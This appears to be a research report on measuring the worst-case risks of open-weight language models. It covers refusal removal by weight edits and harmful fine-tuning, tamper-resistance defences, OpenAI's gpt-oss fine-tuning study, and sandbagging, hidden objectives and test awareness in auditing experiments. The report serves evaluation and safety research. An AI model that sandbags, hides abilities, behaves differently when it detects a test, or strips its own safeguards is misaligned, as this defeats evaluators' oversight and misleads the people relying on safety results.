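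Even with that limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmful examples with a jailbreak built into them was usually the most effective, but it averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. An evaluator who can run only one method therefore loses little by using the simpler one. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models were no more resistant in a shorter test, where harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

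In September 2026, Shi and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights. Earlier tests had used models with up to about 70 billion. GLM-5.3-Flash also has a newer design, in which each layer contains 288 small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers edited the weights once, without any training, and a second AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

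| Set of harmful requests | Refused before | Refused after | Reduction in points | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97% | 8% | 89 | 92% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 13% | 84 | 86% |
| JailbreakBench | 94% | 15% | 79 | 84% |
| HarmBench | 92% | 17% | 75 | 82% |
| StrongREJECT | 99% | 38% | 61 | 62% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 48% | 52 | 52% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51% | 10% | 41 | 81% |

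The smallest reduction was 41 points, but the original model refused only half of those requests, so the edit removed four fifths of the refusals. The edit was least effective on SimpleSafetyTests, where about half of the refusals remained.

How often the edited model still refused depended on the subject of the request. In one set, it refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate. In another, it refused 16% of requests about chemical and biological weapons and none of the 31 about cybercrime. The categories are small, but the refusals removed most often include those that matter most to an evaluator worried about weapons and cyberattacks.

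Scores on four tests of general ability moved by no more than one point, although the statistical uncertainty on one of them allows a drop of 3.7 points. Removing a random direction instead did not change how often the model refused, so the effect does not come from damaging the model at random. The study counted refusals but did not grade the harmful answers, so it shows more about the model's willingness to answer harmful requests than about its ability to answer them well. It also tried only one kind of tampering, and fine-tuning might have removed the refusals that remained. Even the lowest figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would meet a refusal.

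In a separate experiment in the same study, Shi and colleagues divided the weights that the edit must change into three groups. Changing one group at a time reduced refusals by 4, 2 or 15 points, while changing all three reduced them by 78. Standard software for this kind of edit, written for older designs, changes only some of these weights in the new model. It reduces refusals by 7 points and gives no error message, so an evaluator who relied on it could have wrongly reported that the model resists tampering.

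Altered models of this kind are already in circulation. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a pilot test published in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, examined how models respond to requests that would help terrorists and found almost no guardrails left on abliterated open-weight models.

### Defences against tampering

If developers could make safeguards survive tampering, access to the weights would change worst-case risk estimates much less. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a closed model can restrict the training or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that every protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights before release.

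TAR is the best-known attempt to do this. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that resisted the attacks, with accuracy of 36% after the best one. But the model had trouble writing fluently, and its score on the conversation test fell from 78% to 12%, so it would be of little use to anyone, including attackers.

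Hossain and colleagues found much the same with a version of TAR meant to protect refusals. It lowered the worst harm score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model, but it also cut the score on a difficult general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Wrong answers caused most of that drop, and answers in the wrong format caused the rest.

They then applied seven published defences to three models and attacked the defended models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others left the average harm score on the two chat models within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

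How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Under this attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, neither of the two defences they tuned this way brought any model's score below 0.82. A developer who had tested only the weak attack could have reported success in good faith. Differences in attack strength may also explain why, according to an earlier review they quote, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best resist several hundred.

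Weak defences still have some value against accidents. A defence called CRL did almost nothing against malicious tampering, but it lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

All of these defences try to block access to something the model has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the missing knowledge back. This fits the unlearning results, since tampering can't recover knowledge the model never had. However, attacks on activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests, and filtering did better when combined with defences added after training. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the developers'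 own tests, and such figures have tended to shrink when others repeated the tests.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair a finished model, and an attacker with suitable data could still try to teach the model what it lacks. Filtering is also harder for some subjects than for others. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which a developer would not want to filter out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing its weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

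That leaves refusals to prevent misuse of the remaining ability. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) raised the model's rate of harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% without changing its weights.

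## Fine-tuning a model to measure its greatest dangerous capability

A harmful compliance rate of 99.4% means that a model refuses almost no harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. Someone with the weights can also train the model on biology or hacking problems until it gets better at them, and a count of refusals wouldn't measure that improvement. Malicious fine-tuning is a test in which the evaluator removes the refusals and then raises the model's dangerous ability as far as possible.

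### Lost refusals and new ability

Take a test that gives zero for a refused question. If a model answers a share c of the questions and gets a share q of those right, its score is c × q. Write c₀ and q₀ for the values before fine-tuning, and c₁ and q₁ for the values after. Then

gain in score = (c₁ − c₀) × q₀ + c₁ × (q₁ − q₀).

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by removing refusals and by adding new ability. Suppose a model answers 10% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 6%. After fine-tuning, it answers all of them and gets 70% right. If it had answered every question with its original accuracy, it would have scored 60%, so 54 points of the 64-point gain come from lost refusals and 10 from new ability.

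An attack success rate mostly measures how often a model answers instead of refusing. Once the model answers everything, the rate can't rise any further, so models that are right 60% and 90% of the time may both score close to 100%. To separate the gain due to fewer refusals from the gain due to greater capability, an evaluator needs a third measurement, on a version of the model that no longer refuses but has no other extra training.

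### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took all three measurements before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion weights, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. The cost of computing alone might not prevent such an attacker from doing so. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Expertise,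 data and the cost of failed experiments are probably bigger obstacles.

In the first stage of training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell close to zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test.

In the second stage, the researchers made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about lab protocols to which another model had added mistakes. The training data also included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP would no longer have been a good test of this version. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It could also use a browser, but they blocked websites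 that contained solutions.

They wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. They used a helpful-only o3 for biology and, for cybersecurity, the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

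### Where the gains came from

Four tests measured the model's capability in biology. One has multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological weapon. In ProtocolQA, the model must find mistakes in published lab protocols, and in TroubleshootingBench it must find them in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves. The study shows the scores in charts, and a machine-written summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists them as numbers.

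| Model | Practical know-how | Weapons questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before the test | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Best rival open model | 74.6% (Kimi K2) | 76.8% (Qwen3 Thinking) | 23.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 18.4% (DeepSeek R1) |
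| Helpful-only o3 with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Human expert level | 80% | 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The original model refused to answer the weapons questions and scored zero. Removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points it gained. It seldom refused on the other three tests, where removing refusals changed its score by −4.0 to +0.7 points. Browsing added 8.4 points on practical know-how.

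The biology training added the least, between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Some of these gains are too small to mean much. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the final model's 1.7-point lead over the original amounts to about two questions.

Most of the rise therefore didn't depend on having the weights. A chat service can offer browsing, and a developer can give evaluators a helpful-only model. The researchers also used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the rival models' refusals on the weapons questions, and those models scored between 66.6% and 76.8%. Only the biology training needed fine-tuning. But this is one model, and the researchers expected only modest improvements because OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning. A model with less training might gain more.

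The study concludes that the tuned model was less capable than o3 on average. On the test of practical know-how, the tuned model is one point ahead of o3 in the study's text, but 1.2 points behind in the listed scores and in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). It scored lower than o3 on the other three tests. In four further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

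The cybersecurity training achieved even less. On professional-level challenges, the tuned model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 points below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches.

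The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps. Neither added more than four points. To estimate what persistence would achieve, they fitted a version of the repeated-sampling formula,

success after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that one try works and α is below 1 if retries tend to fail in the same way. By this estimate, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

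### How far to trust the result

The scores after fine-tuning are still lower bounds on capability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have had better results by letting a model delegate parts of a task to helper models.

OpenAI's researchers did not fine-tune the three rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. The comparison therefore understates what the rivals could do and overstates how much gpt-oss advanced on them. This makes the conclusion that its release added little safer than it first appears. However, any estimate of the total danger from open models is less reliable, because the researchers did not measure the worst case for the rivals.

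The tests are also proxies. Most consist of harmless questions about skills a weapons maker would need, and a good score doesn't prove that a novice could complete the work in a lab. The results depend heavily on the test. Every model that answered the weapons questions scored more than three times the expert level, but no model reached that level on either of the two protocol tests. Someone who thinks the weapons questions matter most could draw a more worrying conclusion from the same table than OpenAI did.

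OpenAI was also judging its own product, which it wanted to release, and it has not published the tuned weights. Outsiders can repeat the experiment on the public weights, but only after the release, when their results can no longer prevent it. Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticize the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks.

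METR did not test gpt-oss itself. It read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI restricted the review to suggestions about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent:

- Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores.
- Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA.
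- Show how scores change with more computation at test time.
- State what resources the assumed attacker has.
- Separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.
- Publish clear criteria for the High level.

Two of the six concern ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the expert level. A model that passed it might have counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it fixed the problem and reran all the models. It also added the protocols with inserted mistakes to the training data.

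METR considers the first five urgent requests met and the last only partly met. OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. It told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it registered them. Readers can check that the tuned model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

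OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It rejected a recommendation to choose the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little gain. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own breakdown adds up to eight. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions did not change.

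### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If an attacker can already download something equally capable, one more such model changes little. On a single test, a simple measure is

marginal capability = score of the new model − best score among models already available,

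or zero if the difference is negative. For the tuned gpt-oss, this gives 1.1 points on practical know-how, zero on the weapons questions, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. The study treats this as a small addition to what open models could do in biology, and the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, calls the net new harm "limited" (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That is a judgement about how much a few points matter. The lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, and gpt-oss held it even before the fine-tuning.

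OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but while it was still testing, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On the test of practical know-how, the tuned model's lead shrank from 7.0 points over DeepSeek R1 to 1.1 over Kimi K2, although gpt-oss had not changed. The new models did not change the marginal figure on the other three tests, because DeepSeek R1 either remained the best rival or had already beaten the tuned model.

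A developer that waits for a competitor to release first can therefore report a lower marginal risk for the same model. Small increases can also add up. If each of ten releases scores 3 points above the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the best open model ends up scoring 30 points higher. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

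It is also unclear which models belong in the baseline. An evaluator who thinks attackers can easily jailbreak closed models would include them, which makes almost any open release look harmless, while one who counts only open models will find a larger marginal risk. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline and that evaluators often struggle to establish one.

### Government tests of newer open models

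Open models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading US models. By July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, then the leading open model, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

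UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The other uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

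| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control over what code runs | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

A worst-case estimate should give more weight to Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten trials than to its average results, which look far from dangerous. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten trials leave the true chance very uncertain, since anything from about 0.3% to 45% fits the result. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets would usually be harder.

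Neither assessment reports any malicious fine-tuning. The institutes published the Kimi K3 results on July 23, a few days before the weights were due, and ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI made no special effort to draw out better performance and says it probably underestimated the models slightly.

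Refusals can't explain much of any shortfall. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, which the testers overcame by asking again. In the formula for the gain, c was already close to 1, so fine-tuning could raise the scores only by making the models more capable. The small gains on gpt-oss suggest this might not help much. But OpenAI trained that model on just 264 challenges, and the models of 2026 are much better at long tasks, so they may learn more from the same kind of training. Until someone runs the experiment on a model like Kimi K3, its official scores are best read as a lower bound on its capability.

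Kimi K3 has also raised the baseline for later models. A later open model that reaches step 18 of the network attack would add almost nothing by the marginal measure, but it would have added seven steps if Moonshot had never released Kimi K3.

### Removing dangerous material before training

The gpt-oss study tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data works. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models in the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

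So halving the biology text had no visible effect. The researchers suggest that an attacker may gain little from training gpt-oss on more of it. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models may differ in other ways, and half of a very large collection may be enough to learn most of what it contains. The researchers did not test the effect of restoring the filtered documents, and they list this as one reason they may have underestimated the model.

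More thorough filtering has done better. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from several experiments that removing a whole field of science from the training data can give lasting protection, but removing a narrow topic or examples of a tendency such as toxicity does not. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Methods are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

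*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence on whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. Its filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. This is a strong result against a casual attacker, but the attacker in the gpt-oss study has far more money. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens in 2.1 million chip-hours. At that rate, 300 million tokens would take a few hundred chip-hours and cost less than $1,000. A seven-figure budget would pay for over a thousand times as much training, although the attacker might struggle to find enough suitable text. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome.

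Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks it failed, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model.

These figures don't show whether fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points. An attacker could train the public weights on hacking material from elsewhere. The 90.5% is a rough guide to what they might regain, though training on particular tasks could raise the model's score further. Moonshot could best test this, since it knows exactly what it removed and could train a private copy on that material before releasing the next model.

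## Looking for abilities and behaviour that a model hides in tests

An evaluator who sees a model refuse knows that the model's score may understate its ability. It is harder to notice when a model answers every question but does worse than it could, or when it behaves well only in tests.

### Why more queries may not help

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. It could be a phrase, a date or the layout of a file. Someone can plant a trigger by tampering with the training data, but triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested with very little snow and then used by someone who drives only in snow. Queries reveal the behaviour only if they contain the trigger. If the trigger is a password of ten random lower-case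 letters, a million guesses have about a one in 141 million chance of including it.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Sandbagging could also emerge in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions correctly but answers only 40%, making the mistakes a weaker model would make. Another thousand questions would only give the evaluator a more precise estimate of the 40%.

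A model can also notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. This is called test awareness, and extra queries don't help if they all contain the same signs. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

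The three problems overlap because a sign of testing can trigger sandbagging. Someone with white-box access can also train the model on the task, read its activations, or change them.

### Password-locked models

To check whether a method uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that score without the password.

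Most of the locked models had 7 billion weights, and the tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Explaining faults was the only task where performance stayed well below the level reached with the password. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

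The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models performed better than Llama-7B but often far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because nobody can write good demonstrations at a skill level above their own.

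An evaluator who can't demonstrate a task may still recognize correct answers and be able to reward them through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and fault explanation. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward because it was imitating a very weak model.

These locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding abilities. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, unlocking a model took two to four times as much data if it had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards.

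The study shows what fine-tuning can do, but not how much more it reveals than queries alone, because the researchers did not specifically try to make the locks resist jailbreaks. Evaluators might also be able to use a developer's fine-tuning service instead of the weights.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared the methods more directly in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the hidden ability, but changes to activations did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from models with a new, tougher lock. Weight access therefore seems to matter more for long answers than for multiple-choice ones, at least for abilities hidden this way.

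### Finding the sandbaggers without knowing which they are

Evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is hiding anything, which makes their task harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had to find which ones sandbagged, with a small model it knew to be honest for comparison.

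Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to underperform by imitating the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this on many tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces instead of two. The first team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the second team.

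The second team had the weights throughout but could fine-tune the models only in the second phase. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, in this case one associated with dishonest statements. The second phase took another 80 person-hours. The table gives the team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

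| Model | Truth | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, where coin tosses would average 2.5. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, and prompts that raised scores often raised the honest models' scores as much. But the team may have exaggerated its estimates, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

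The probes could have helped, since their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the honest comparison model across many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. The probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, which were unrelated to sandbagging. On Oak, the final-layer probe scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password.

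Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of each test was much more effective. It raised Cedar's scores above the level Cedar reached with the password. The team had no time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. That increase would overstate the sandbagging, because the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points.

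Honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. This matters less for a worst-case estimate of ability, because the evaluator uses the higher score whatever caused the gain. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train sandbagging away instead of relying on detecting it.

Two less direct kinds of fine-tuning did worse. Training on one test and measuring performance on another worked for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after training on a science demonstration, but not for Oak. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests improved none of the scores, although it worked for Hofstätter and colleagues. Removing refusals, as OpenAI did in the first stage of its gpt-oss test, might therefore leave sandbagging in place. OpenAI's second stage, which trained the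 model on biology and hacking tasks, was closer to the more direct fine-tuning that worked better.

Cruder sandbagging was easier to find. In a practice game with simpler models, the team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying prompts, and did not wrongly accuse any other model. Ten models and one team are too few to give reliable detection rates for any method. Future models might also resist training in ways that password-locked models don't, for example by always failing during reinforcement learning, which leaves no good answers to reward.

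### Weights and training data in Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which inspired the Institute's, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective rather than a hidden ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour without knowing what it might be. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

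The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, while the team that failed could only query the model. The game therefore shows that the weights and data together helped, but not how much each contributed. The successful teams found important clues in the data. The training documents described the reward models' flaws, so a text search could lead a team towards the objective without any use of the weights. The comparison would have been much more useful with a fifth team that had the data and queries but no weights, and a sixth that had the weights but no data.

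### Reading and changing the signs of test awareness

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. This search misses awareness that affects the model's activations but isn't written down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the written reasoning showed test awareness 0.8% of the time and the activations showed unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. A later Anthropic study with a different tool found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

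To test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, an evaluator has to alter that awareness, not just detect it. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour it did not disclose. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about testing, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Both changes went in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the remarks affect behaviour. The experiment required control over the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't have, but no access to the weights.

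Editing text can't remove unspoken awareness. For that, researchers change activations, a technique known as steering. They find a direction t much as they would find a refusal direction, but by comparing prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use. While the model runs, they replace its activations x with

x′ = x − k × t,

where k sets the strength of the change. This shows how the model behaves when it registers fewer signs of a test.

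The effects of steering have varied between models. According to the forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, from 0% to 8%. In Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and little change elsewhere. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, steering also made Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, steering increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models.

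Steering might create the behaviour it appears to uncover. Anthropic raises one version of this objection. Opus 4.6 may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Steering would then remove a working safeguard, and the steered model would behave worse than the unsteered one. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be very hard to test. One could, for instance, compare the steered model's behaviour with how the unsteered model behaves in realistic scenarios with few signs of testing.

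Steering can also damage a model in less specific ways. Evaluators can check for this by comparing against a random direction and testing general ability, as Shi and colleagues did for refusals. Even then, t may mix test awareness with general suspicion, because prompts that look like tests often look like traps. An increase under steering is therefore a reason to investigate further, while the lack of one is only weak reassurance, since t may have missed part of the test awareness. thezvi notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its spoken awareness but had little effect on the unspoken kind.

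Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in which researchers mostly read the model's activations. They used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short written descriptions. In one simulated conversation, the model gave months of sensible emotional support to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither side mentioned grading, but the tool described one reply as a "scoring-maximizing model-written response". In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised that its refusals were being tested and complied with the request anyway, so test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and had already been flagged by monitoring, so they can't show how common any of this is. The descriptions may also be wrong.

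Anthropic used a black-box check for sandbagging, in which another model read 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests of a helpful-only version and 300 from hacking tests. None of the transcripts scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. This check would probably catch obvious deliberate mistakes, but reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar. Fine-tuning Mythos 5.1 on a few correct demonstrations would be a stronger check.

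Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that a short evaluation would miss it. The researchers told the model to take a harmless action 1% of the time and drew 4,000 samples per setting, so a model that followed the instruction would act about 40 times in each. The model never acted when it had to find its own source of randomness, and it acted less than 1% of the time when the prompt included a random code. For now, this way of hiding behaviour seems hard for the model without outside help.

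### A theorem on black-box tests

Srivastava's paper, from February 2026, asks how far wrong a black-box estimate can be if a model may have a hidden trigger. The quantity to estimate is the deployment risk, meaning the average harm per input in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper uses these symbols:

- ε is the chance that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the chance that an input in real use contains it.
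- L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.
- m is the number of queries.

The main theorem covers adaptive evaluators, who may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. For any such evaluator, there is a possible model on which the expected error is at least

(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

The proof places the trigger at random on a share ε of all possible inputs. Each new query has probability ε of hitting the trigger, however the evaluator chooses it, because the evaluator learns nothing from earlier misses about where the trigger is. The chance of any hit in m queries is therefore at most mε. Without a hit, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers. Their risks differ by εL on average, so an evaluator who can't tell them apart has an expected error of at least εL/4.

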